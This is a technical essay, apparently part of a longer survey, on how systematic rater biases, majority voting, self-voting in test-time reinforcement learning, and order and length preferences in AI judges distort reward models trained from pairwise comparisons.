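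*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a rater's sharpness can't be identified without a calibration reward function, meaning a set of cases whose true scores are already known. The bars can serve this purpose because their angles are known. Over all participants, one step of true difference was worth 1.14 in log-odds. Xing finds that looking at one bar for a second longer than at the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it. Dividing 0.91 by 1.14 puts the effect of the extra second at about 0.8 of a step, a conversion that would be impossible without the known angles. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

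*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) estimates a bonus from the votes themselves, using a separate term for attributes such as verbosity. But a larger bonus combined with lower quality scores for the verbose answers would fit the same votes.

A good fit does not show that the votes are unbiased. In the example, B's log-odds over A are 0.2, A's over D are 0.5 and B's over D are 0.7. The first two add up to the third, as they would if the votes were unbiased, so Bradley–Terry scores fit the biased votes perfectly.

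Subtracting a bonus also assumes that the unit is the same for every pair, and Xing shows how much can go wrong if it isn't, even with no bonus. Take three new answers, P, Q and R, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters find the difference between Q and R easy to see but the other differences hard. P beats Q in 60% of votes, P beats R in 60%, and Q beats R in 88%, so the majority is correct for every pair. But if each pair receives the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total share of wins. P's shares add up to 120% and Q's to 128%, so the fit puts Q first.

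### Two preferences behind the same comparisons

Correcting the order of the answers to a prompt may still not be enough to choose between policies, because a policy can gain on some prompts while losing on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm given only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can pick the most preferred policy for every possible set of available policies and every possible preference between policies.

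The proof needs only two policies, which give the same answers except on two prompts. Suppose one prompt is a medical question, which policy 1 answers better, and the other is a request to polish a letter, which policy 2 answers better. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt. The first values the better medical answer at 5 points and the better letter at 1, so she prefers policy 1. The second reverses these values and prefers policy 2. Both developers would produce the same record of comparisons. An algorithm given only this record must make the same choice for both, so it will be wrong for one of them.

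This argument involves no bias, and every comparison in it is correct. But coarsening has removed the size of each gap, which is needed both to correct a bias and to weigh one prompt against another.

The theorem is about the worst case. If one policy were better on every prompt, the comparisons would be enough to choose it. Whitfill and Slocum tested how often the problem arises with real raters. They asked experienced labellers to compare answers on three prompts, to state how much they would pay for each improvement, and then to choose between two policies that differed only on those prompts. In 83% of 401 trials, training on the comparisons alone favoured the policy that the labeller preferred, against 90% for training on the stated amounts. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, comparisons favoured the preferred policy 33% of the time and stated amounts 92%. Comparisons were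 enough in most trials, but did badly when the choice depended on which improvement was larger.

The theorem would not apply under the Bradley–Terry assumption. If votes are noisy and their log-odds equal the difference in value, the first developer would choose the better medical answer 99% of the time and the better letter 73% of the time. These percentages would be reversed for the second developer, so their records would differ. But this requires the sharpness $a$ to be the same on both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying all values by one common factor leaves the preference between policies unchanged, although this is not guaranteed if the factor varies between prompts. Suppose the first developer's raters find medical errors hard to spot, so that $a$ is 0.2 there, but notice clumsy wording at once, so that $a$ is 5. Her 5-point difference on the medical prompt becomes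 a log-odds of 1, and her 1-point difference on the letter becomes a log-odds of 5. The second developer would produce exactly the same votes with $a = 1$ throughout.

Whitfill and Slocum reject the assumption for a related reason. Raters would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it nearly every time, and they would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice just as often, even though the second choice matters much more. Whitfill and Slocum also object that nobody observes the share when each pair is compared only once, although a reward model partly compensates by pooling similar pairs. Their statistical evidence is weaker. They observe that the amounts labellers would pay have a more peaked distribution than the logistic, but Bradley–Terry requires only the noise within a comparison to be logistic, not the distribution of gaps across different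 pairs.

Their own remedy is to collect the amounts, and they gathered more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers. The labellers said what they would pay but didn't pay it. A labeller who likes long answers will presumably offer more for them, so the amounts would contain the length bonus too. But a bonus known in dollars can be subtracted from an amount in dollars.

### A shift in graded labels that did little harm

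In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the idea that systematic bias is the harder error to remove. They train reward models on graded comparisons, in which a rater chooses one of seven levels from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their model scores each answer, and six thresholds divide the possible differences between the two scores into the seven levels. Training fits the thresholds and the scores together.

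They then corrupted the training labels in two ways and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. What they call systematic shift noise moves a label by one level, while random noise replaces it with a label drawn uniformly from all seven levels. The model trained on uncorrupted labels scored 0.843.

| Labels corrupted | Score after one-level shifts | Score after random replacement | Winners reversed by random replacement |
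|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 43% |

Shifting every label did not visibly harm the model, while replacing every label at random left it little better than guessing. The score was higher with 100% of labels shifted than with 75%, so differences of a few hundredths are probably variation between training runs. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the fitted thresholds absorb systematic biases.

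Their formula for the shift does not support that reading. Each selected label moves up or down one level with equal probability, stopping at the ends of the scale, so the expected change is zero except at the ends. By the definitions used here, this is random noise with small steps, and it would largely average out over thousands of training pairs regardless of the thresholds. A one-level step can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse the winner by turning +1 into −1. Random replacement picks the opposite side three times in seven for labels that weren't ties, which gives the last column of the table for those labels. The experiment therefore compares mild random noise with severe random noise.

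They describe the shift as annotators consistently overestimating or underestimating the strength of a preference, but that description fits a different error. Annotators who overestimate would turn +1 into +2 and −1 into −2. Fitted thresholds could largely correct for this error by moving closer to zero, and it too would leave every winner unchanged.

A constant offset would move every label the same way, for example one level in favour of the first answer. Thresholds that can move independently could also absorb most of this shift, by each moving to its neighbour's position, although the levels at the top of the scale would merge. Afsharrad and colleagues did not test a constant offset, and they ran their noise tests only on the version of their model that forces the thresholds to be symmetric around zero. In that version, a tie always corresponds to a range of score differences centred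 on zero, so the thresholds cannot follow a one-way shift.

The bonuses in the four-answer example are an even harder case. If raters moved each label one level towards the longer answer, the shift would favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Because the same six thresholds apply to every pair, adjusting them could not cancel the shift, and the reward model could fit the labels better by giving longer answers higher scores.

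## A majority vote among raters who share a lean

An organisation that collects several votes on the same pair of answers can keep the share of votes each answer received, or only the majority verdict, which applies a 50% threshold to that share. In the previous section's ranking, answer A was better than answer B by 0.4, but B's larger bonus gave it 55% of the votes. If 101 raters compare the two, the split might be 56 votes to 45 in B's favour, but the majority verdict would record only that B won.

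### The jury theorem and its reversal

The usual argument for majority verdicts comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently chooses correctly with the same probability $p$. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being correct rises toward one if $p$ is above one half and falls toward zero if $p$ is below one half.

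We can see why by starting with an odd number of voters and adding two. The new voters change the verdict only if the existing majority leads by one vote and they both vote against it. When the lead is one vote, we can treat the other votes as tied and one voter as having decided the verdict, correctly with probability $p$. The new voters then overturn a correct verdict with probability $p(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)p^2$. They are more likely to overturn a wrong verdict than a correct one exactly when $p$ exceeds one half.

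For A and B, $p$ is 0.45, so every additional pair of raters makes the verdict worse.

| Raters behind each verdict | Verdicts for the worse answer | Log-odds in favour of the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.2 |
| 11 | 63% | 0.55 |
| 101 | 84% | 1.7 |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 7.2 |

These raters are independent in the theorem's sense, since nobody copies anybody else. They share a lean only because the same bonus affects each of them.

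A lean does this damage only on pairs where it makes raters choose the better answer less than half the time. Suppose raters choose correctly 70% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs, and 45% of the time on the rest, where the worse answer has a feature they like. Single votes are then wrong 32.5% of the time, and majority verdicts of 101 raters only 8.4% of the time. This large improvement explains why majority verdicts are attractive. But practically all the remaining errors favour the same feature, so a reward model can learn them as a rule.

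### What a reward model learns from the verdicts

Suppose a developer collects many pairs with the same gap and the same bonuses as A and B. If each label is a single rater's vote, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the data perfectly scores the biased answer 0.2 higher. If each label is the majority vote of 101 raters, the model scores it 1.7 higher. When the share of raters who prefer the biased answer is close to 50%, taking the majority of $n$ raters multiplies the log-odds by about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, which is about 8 for 101 raters.

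The effect on the policy is much larger. With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.1$ and two answers that start out equally probable, the ideal policy produces B about 7 times as often as A after training on single votes, and more than 20 million times as often after training on the verdicts.

Majority verdicts also enlarge true differences. Without the bonuses, A's lead of 0.4 would have become 3.8. Small gaps all grow by roughly the same factor, so a developer could offset the enlargement with a larger $\beta$. But a known bonus would also have to be rescaled before it is subtracted. Subtracting B's extra bonus of 0.6 corrected the order when the log-odds came from single votes, but subtracting it from B's majority-vote lead of 1.7 leaves B, the wrong answer, ahead by 1.1.

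Someone who knows that each verdict came from 101 independent raters can work back from 84% of verdicts to 55% of individual votes, and then subtract the bonus. With 1,001 raters, fewer than one verdict in a thousand goes to A, so the verdicts are nearly all the same and the share of individual votes is hard to estimate from them. The developer avoids both problems by keeping the vote counts.

### Correlated noise and the effective number of raters

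Raters may also make the same random mistakes, perhaps because they share a confusing instruction on one particular day. Let the errors of $n$ raters each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum contains $n$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

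The group is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, 101 raters are equivalent to about 9 independent raters, and 1,001 are equivalent to just under 10. The limit is $1/\rho = 10$. Correlation therefore weakens the effect the jury theorem describes, whether raters lean toward the better answer or the worse one. If each rater has a 55% chance of choosing the worse answer, the majority chooses it in only a little over 60% of cases, even when very many raters vote.

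Using more groups reduces correlated noise if the groups err independently of each other. In the earlier example, a thousand raters in five groups of 200 counted as about 48 independent raters, but in a hundred groups of ten they would count as 526. A shared lean appears in every group, so dividing the raters differently doesn't reduce it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk put this distinction into a formula for the rater states introduced earlier. By a rater's state they mean mood, attention and self-control under the conditions of the work. Let $p_0$ be the probability of preferring one answer in the ordinary state, $f$ the fraction of votes that raters cast in a shifted state, and $\delta$ the change in probability that the shifted state causes. The pooled share is then

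$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

The correlation $\rho$ does not appear in it, so a common shift moves the share even when the raters are independent.

Correlation makes the shift harder to notice. In the earlier example, $f$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.15, so the shift is 3 points. With 1,000 independent raters, the standard error of the share is about 1.6 points, and the shift is nearly twice as large. If correlation reduces the effective number of raters to 48, the standard error is about 7 points, and the shift is easy to mistake for chance. If the developer keeps only the majority verdicts of panels of 101 independent raters, the 3-point shift in the share becomes a shift of about 23 points in the verdicts, because a share of 53% produces a majority about 73% of the time.

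Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under sustained strain come to favour answers that immediately acknowledge emotions, validate unconditionally and delay advice. Workers may carry strain from content moderation into preference voting, or the prompts they vote on may themselves be about self-harm or abuse. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The effect on preference votes remains a hypothesis, since they have not measured it.

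One prediction is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with the time they have spent on distressing material. Testing this would require developers' private records of who labelled what. The hypothesis would lose support if votes stayed stable over time once researchers controlled for prompt topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

### A third of the labels changed, and a teacher with a tilt

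Two experiments from 2026 show that random and systematic errors affect training differently. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined random errors. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and treated its scores as the true scores. They formed 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on the judge's choices in these 300,000 comparisons.

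To test a small model, they generated up to 8,192 answers to a new prompt, picked the one the small model scored highest, and looked up the judge's score for it. The best improvement from this method grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in training.

They then replaced the judge's exact choices with random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the trend remained. For the smallest model, the curve explained 95% of the variation in the improvement, compared with 99% without noise. The curve therefore kept its shape, but these percentages don't measure whether the improvements were as large as before.

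The conditions suited averaging because the Bradley–Terry draws always gave the better answer more than a 50% chance of winning, as the jury theorem requires, and changed labels mostly on close pairs. Each pair received a single label, so the averaging took place across pairs with similar features. The experiment could not reveal a lean in the judge, because Aouad and colleagues used the judge's own scores as the standard of quality.

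In the *ABC-Align* simulation introduced earlier, the teacher makes systematic errors because it scores items with tilted weights. Even at a tilt of 0.5, the proportion of pairs it mislabels is typically only about a tenth of the proportion that Aouad and colleagues changed. But a reward model that learns from the teacher alone approaches the tilted weights, and more labels only bring it closer to them.

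The learner in this simulation had 5,000 labels from the teacher and 50 trusted labels from noisy annotators who have no lean. When the tilt was 0.4 or less, the teacher's labels alone gave better results than the trusted labels alone. With only 50 labels to estimate 20 weights, random error does more harm than a small bias.

The proposed method combines the two sources. At each training step it calculates how the trusted labels would adjust the reward model and how the teacher's labels on the same pairs would adjust it. The difference between the two adjustments is an estimate of the teacher's bias. The method removes a fraction $a$ of that bias, so a fraction $1 - a$ remains, however many teacher labels there are. Removing all of it would bring in the full random error of the small trusted set. When teacher labels are plentiful, the best compromise is

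$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias in the adjustment, $n$ is the number of trusted labels, and $S$ is the part of their variance that the teacher's labels on the same pairs cannot explain. If $B$ is 0.1 and $S$ is 1, the method should remove a third of the bias with 50 trusted labels and 98% of it with 5,000.

In the simulation, this combination nearly matched the teacher-only model when the tilt was small and gradually lost accuracy as the tilt grew. Although the trusted labels were only pairwise choices, they could correct the bias because the method estimates it across many pairs at once, using the features they share, rather than repairing each label.

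A second experiment used real preference data, with human labels on 5% of the training pairs and a teacher's labels on the rest. *ABC-Align* describes these teachers' errors as concentrated on particular styles, such as verbosity and formatting. The last three columns give the accuracy of the resulting reward models on held-out human choices.

| Teacher | Agreement with human labels | Trusted labels only | Both sources pooled | With correction |
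|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simply pooling the labels helped with the better teachers and hurt with the worse ones, while the correction improved on the trusted labels every time. The gain in the last row is puzzling. An untrained teacher's labels contain no information about human preferences, so removing all of its bias should lead back to about 66%, and an earlier method that does this scored 66%. The extra five points probably come from something other than repaired bias, perhaps the method's damping of noisy training steps, or from chance. The comparison has no error ranges, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in the other rows has the same source.

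### Models that vote on their own answers

Some developers have no trusted labels, so they train a model using a majority vote among its own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and training rewards the attempts that gave that answer. The attempts are the raters, and they share a lean toward any mistake the model tends to make.

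Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two errors exactly for questions with two possible answers. Let $B$ now be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that the majority of $m$ attempts differs from that more probable answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

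$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V$$

If the model's chance of a correct answer differs from one half by at least $\gamma$, then $V$ is at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$, which goes to 0 as the number of attempts $m$ grows. The chance of a wrong label then goes to 0 where $B$ is 0 and to 1 where $B$ is 1. Across many questions, the proportion of wrong labels approaches the proportion of questions on which the model leans the wrong way.

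Agreement among the attempts doesn't show which case applies, since a model's attempts can be nearly unanimous and still wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that without outside supervision nobody can generally identify a wrong majority, and they designed their method to deal only with the random part of the error.

The lean also grows, because training changes the voters. Suppose the wrong answer has a 55% chance, attempts that reach it earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. If $\beta$ is 1 and each round penalizes drift from the previous round's model, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e$ each round. Its chance rises from 55% to 77%, then 90%, then 96%. A correct answer that starts at 55% gains in the same way.

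Correct majorities are common enough that the method often works. In tests by Wang and colleagues, plain majority training raised accuracy in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. In the worst recorded fall, a small Qwen model dropped from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of 1,351 mathematics questions. They attribute such failures to repeated reinforcement of wrong majorities. That probably does not fully explain this one, because their own method raised the same model to 45.3% on the same questions without any outside check on the majority.

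Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the proportion of wrong majorities rises sharply as questions get harder. To add evidence from outside the vote, they had a second language model turn each attempt's calculations into a short program and run it, then gave extra votes to attempts whose answer matched the program's output. The check can overturn a wrong majority only if some attempts reached the right answer.

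On the AIME 2024 competition problems, a small mathematics model scored 7.7% before training, 15.8% after plain majority training and 20.8% with the check. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, the same model scored 32.7%, 73.0% and 74.6%, and the 1.6-point gain from the check is smaller than the variation between runs. Liao and colleagues also split MATH-500 by difficulty. The check added 0.2 points on the easiest questions, where plain majority training already scored 95%, and 2 points on the hardest, where plain majority training scored 47%.

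## AI judges that favour the answer shown first

An AI judge is a language model that reads two answers to a prompt and names the better one. Developers often use AI judges because they cost less than human raters. A judge's verdict may depend on which answer comes first. This bias is systematic, but unlike a bias that human raters share, it can be made to favour either answer by changing the order. Anyone can therefore reverse the order and ask again.

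### The same pair in both orders

Let $d = s_A - s_B$ be the true difference between answers A and B, measured in log-odds, and suppose the judge adds a bonus $c$ to whichever answer it reads first. The gap it perceives is $d + c$ when A comes first and $d - c$ when B does. If its noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, A's chances of winning are

$$P(\text{A wins, A first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+c)}} \qquad P(\text{A wins, B first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-c)}}$$

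Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, and the judge gives whichever answer is shown first a bonus of 1. A then wins 82% of the time when it is shown first and 38% when it is shown second. An experimenter would conclude that A is better by 1.5 if A were always shown first, or that B is better by 0.5 if A were always shown second.

Either order alone leaves $d$ and $c$ mixed together, but the two orders give two equations for two unknowns. If $\ell_1$ is the log-odds that A wins when first and $\ell_2$ the log-odds when second, then

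$$d = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2} \qquad c = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}$$

In the example, $\ell_1$ is 1.5 and $\ell_2$ is −0.5, so $d$ is exactly 0.5 and $c$ is 1. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that this works even if the judge can declare a tie, because the probability of a tie cancels out of the ratio of A's wins to B's. We don't need to know the bonus beforehand, whereas the technician had to know her thermometer's offset. The method also gives the bonus in log-odds, the unit in which we need to subtract it.

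### Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities

Pooling the votes from the two orders without first converting each share to log-odds gives the right sign but underestimates the difference. The average of 82% and 38% is 60%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4, while the true difference of 0.5 should give A 62% of the votes. The estimate is too small because the logistic curve is steeper near 50% than near the ends, so showing A first adds 20 points to its share while showing it second subtracts 24.

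Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that, when there is an order bonus, averaging the probabilities across both orders always pulls an unequal pair towards 50% but never changes which answer comes out ahead. The pull grows with the bonus $c$. If $c$ were 3, the true difference of 0.5 would look like 0.09.

Shuffling the answers at random without recording their order has the same effect as pooling. It turns the systematic bias into random noise, so with enough votes the better answer comes out ahead, but its measured lead is still too small.

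The understatement varies between pairs, so we can't undo it by multiplying all the gaps by one number. If three answers have true scores spaced 2 apart and the bonus is 1, averaging the probabilities makes neighbouring answers appear 1.67 apart and the two outer ones 3.58 apart. The two neighbouring gaps add up to only 3.34, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three gaps. Cai and colleagues show that this happens for almost any three answers, although the misfit may be small when the bonus is small or the answers are close in score.

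Another common treatment comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the swapping practice. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), the judge sees each pair once in each order, and the experimenter records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. In our example, the judge picks A both times in 31% of cases, picks B both times in 11%, and gives different verdicts in 58%. Our conclusion then depends on how we count the ties.

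| Treatment of the verdicts | A's share | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 82% | 1.5 |
| A always second | 38% | −0.5 |
| Both orders pooled, or each tie counted as half a win | 60% | 0.4 |
| Ties dropped | 73% | 1.0 |
| Log-odds of the two orders averaged | 62% | 0.5 |

Dropping the ties makes the estimated difference twice the true difference, $d$. A's odds of winning both times, relative to B's, are $e^{d+c} \times e^{d-c} = e^{2d}$, so the bonus $c$ cancels but $d$ is doubled. Halving the log-odds of 1.0 gives the true difference, provided that the noise in the two verdicts is independent.

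Averaging the log-odds from the two presentation orders removes the judge's bonus for the first answer, but it requires more votes. If the true difference between the answers is 0.5, a judge with a bonus of 1 needs about 29% more votes than an unbiased judge for the same precision. A judge with a bonus of 3 needs nearly six times as many votes as an unbiased judge, and one with a bonus of 5 needs about forty times as many.

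### A judge without noise

Without noise, the judge always picks the answer with the higher total. If A is better by 0.5 and the answer shown first gets a bonus of 1, A wins by 1.5 when it comes first and loses by 0.5 when B comes first. The two verdicts cancel to a tie, as they would if B were better by 0.5.

Swapping the order stops the bias from favouring either answer, but here the result also no longer shows which answer the judge prefers. If the true difference exceeds the bonus, the better answer wins in both orders. If it is smaller, the result is a tie, and someone who knows that $c$ is 1 learns only that the answers are within 1 of each other, however many times they repeat the comparison.

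This judge registers a gap of 0.5 every time, but the larger bonus hides it. Such a tie therefore needn't mean that the judge can't confidently tell the answers apart, which is how *From Generation to Judgment* interprets it. *JudgeLM* (2023) argues that the tie rule doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable, and instead trains the judge on examples in both orders so that it learns to focus on content. The tie rule prevents a false winner in this example, but it leaves the close pairs undecided. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order bias in real judges is also strongest when the answers are close in quality.

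Other answers can sometimes break the tie. In the ranking example, answers A, B and C have true scores of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0. If the only bias is an order bonus of 0.8, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C in both orders. A must therefore be more than one bonus above C, while B is less than one bonus above C, so A is better than B. This reasoning works without knowing the size of the bonus, as long as it is the same for every pair. C serves as a second threshold, and without an answer at a suitable distance, the tie between A and B would remain.

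Real judges fall between the two cases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when queries were repeated at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets a model's output vary. A verdict also leaves out information the model may have computed. If the experimenter can read the probabilities the model assigns to the two verdicts, averaging their log-odds works on a single pair without repeated sampling.

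### Measured order effects

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) tested six models on five kinds of text, from random-word paragraphs to poems and academic abstracts, with 100 texts of each kind. Each model compared every pair in both orders. Li then estimated either one uniform error rate or two rates, one for when the better text comes first and one for when it comes second. There was no answer key, so Li counted each text's wins and losses and looked for the error rates that best reproduced how far these counts departed from those of a perfect ranking.

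For ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) on short poems, the estimated uniform error rate was 13.0%. The separate estimates were 15.5% with the better poem first and 10.0% with it second, a slight lean towards the second poem. In most cases the two rates were close, which suggests little order bias. But ChatGPT's verdicts were inconsistent for about 39% of the poem pairs, which doesn't fit the estimates. An inconsistent pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, whichever poem is better, so the average error must be at least 19.5%.

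The method probably understates order bias. If order decides only the close pairs, a poem in the middle of the ranking misses some wins over worse poems but avoids about as many losses to better ones, so its total hardly changes. Li also found that the estimates depended on the prompt's wording. Three weaker versions raised ChatGPT's uniform error rate by 46% on average.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* directly measures the bonus an answer gets for being shown first. It uses answers to factual questions, built from true and false statements so that their quality is known. Fifteen judges compared every pair in a pool of 30 answers, in both orders, and the fitted model includes a separate term for position. The table gives some of the results, along with the chance each bonus implies that a judge will pick the first of two equally good answers.

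| Judge | Pools | Bonus for first place (log-odds) | First of two equal answers wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +1.42 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +1.36 | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.95 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.01 | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | −0.84 | 30% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | −1.30 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | −2.40 | 8% |

A negative bonus means the judge favours the second answer. The first three judges have bonuses about as large as the one in our example, yet counting each answer's wins identified the five best answers in every pool. Each pair appeared in both orders, so being shown first helped every answer equally often. The samples are small, especially for Opus, and we can't tell from one set of factual questions how these judges behave elsewhere.

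Even the direction of the bias can differ between studies of the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, a result unlikely by chance ($p = 0.024$). A count like this measures order bias only if the better answers weren't mostly in first place. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bonus of only +0.05 on the factual questions, but Cai and colleagues, who collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, list it among the five most sensitive to order on their largest dataset. The bonus probably depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so measuring it in one setting and subtracting it in another is risky.

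Inconsistency rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because noise can produce inconsistent verdicts as well as order bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. It treats these rates as a measure of order bias, but a noisy judge with no order bias would contradict itself on 47% of pairs with a true difference of 0.5. Independent noise alone can't produce a rate above 50%, or 67% if the judge may declare ties, so order must account for part of Llama3-8B's rate. We can't tell how much of the other two rates is bias.

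### What the experimenter has to control

Swapping works because the experimenter can change which answer comes first without changing either answer. The true difference then stays the same while the bias changes sign. The experimenter also has to record the order, because the pooled votes alone understate the gap.

An experimenter can work out the bonus without showing every pair in both orders. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three true differences add up to zero, so the log-odds that the first answer wins add up to $3c$. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, which lets an experimenter check from the list of comparisons alone whether the votes can determine the bonus.

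This saving relies on the bonus being the same for every pair. In a simulation by Cai and colleagues, letting it vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 raised the typical error in a judge's estimated bonus from 0.04 to 0.11. Ignoring order gave an error of 0.68. Showing each pair in both orders removes the bonus even if it varies between pairs, provided that both answers in a pair gain equally from coming first. If A gained 1.4 from first place and B only 0.6, the log-odds would be 1.9 and −0.1, averaging 0.9 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.4 is a bias in favour of A that swapping the order doesn't reveal.

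Swapping the order of two answers also doesn't remove biases with other triggers, such as length, which stays the same in either position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies judges that grade answers against a written rubric, finds that removing position bias leaves other biases in place and doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to human ratings. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, recovery of the best answers stayed at 61% after a majority vote over both orders, because the judges still favoured elaborate answers.

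## Longer answers in Bradley–Terry reward models

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't cancel a preference for the longer one. A reward model trained on votes that contain this preference will therefore normally reproduce it in its scores, even when training works as intended.

### The score that minimises the loss

When raters compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, A wins a share $q$ of the votes. As before, raters add a bonus $b$ to each answer's true score $s$ and their noise is logistic, so the log-odds of $q$ are $(s_A - s_B) + (b_A - b_B)$.

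Let $g = r_A - r_B$ be the gap between the reward model's scores, and let $p(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$ be the chance of winning that this gap implies. Averaging the reward model's loss over the votes for A and the votes for B gives

$$L(g) = -q \log p(g) - (1 - q)\log(1 - p(g))$$

The slope of this curve is $p(g) - q$. The loss falls as long as the model predicts too small a share for A, and it rises once the prediction is too large. The minimum is where $p(g) = q$, which means that

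$$g = (s_A - s_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

A network flexible enough to reach this minimum on every pair gives each answer the score $r = s + b + c$, where $c$ is a constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot determine.

Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. The fitted advantage for length is then $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, although the true difference in quality is zero. With $n$ comparisons, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n \times 0.6 \times 0.4}$, which is about 0.065 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.0065 for 100,000. The 95% confidence interval is 0.28 to 0.53 for the smaller data set and 0.39 to 0.42 for the larger. The true value of zero is about six standard errors from the estimate in the smaller data set and more than sixty in the larger.

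*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the expected loss over a whole data set is the sum of two parts. The first comes from disagreement in the votes and is a constant that no reward model can reduce. The second is the average distance between the actual vote shares and the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two are equal. In the example, the constant is 0.673 per vote, and a reward model that correctly scored the two answers as equal would add 0.020 to it.

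The theorem also covers votes that no set of scores can reproduce. For example, raters might compare three equally good answers, one short, one medium and one long, and choose the longer of any two 60% of the time, however large the difference in length. Matching these votes would require a score gap of about 0.41 for every pair, but two neighbouring gaps of that size put the short and long answers about 0.81 apart. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the votes on average, counting each pair as often as it appears in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, neighbouring answers end up 0.27 apart, and the model predicts that raters will choose the longer answer 57% of the time in neighbouring pairs and 63% in the outer pair. If nobody compares the short answer with the long one, the neighbouring gaps are 0.41, and the model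 predicts 69% for the missing pair. The choice of pairs affects the size of the length preference, but longer answers score higher in both cases.

### Three sources of a length preference

A reward model may favour long answers because raters like them, because longer answers are better on average, or because the model uses length as a substitute for qualities it can't detect.

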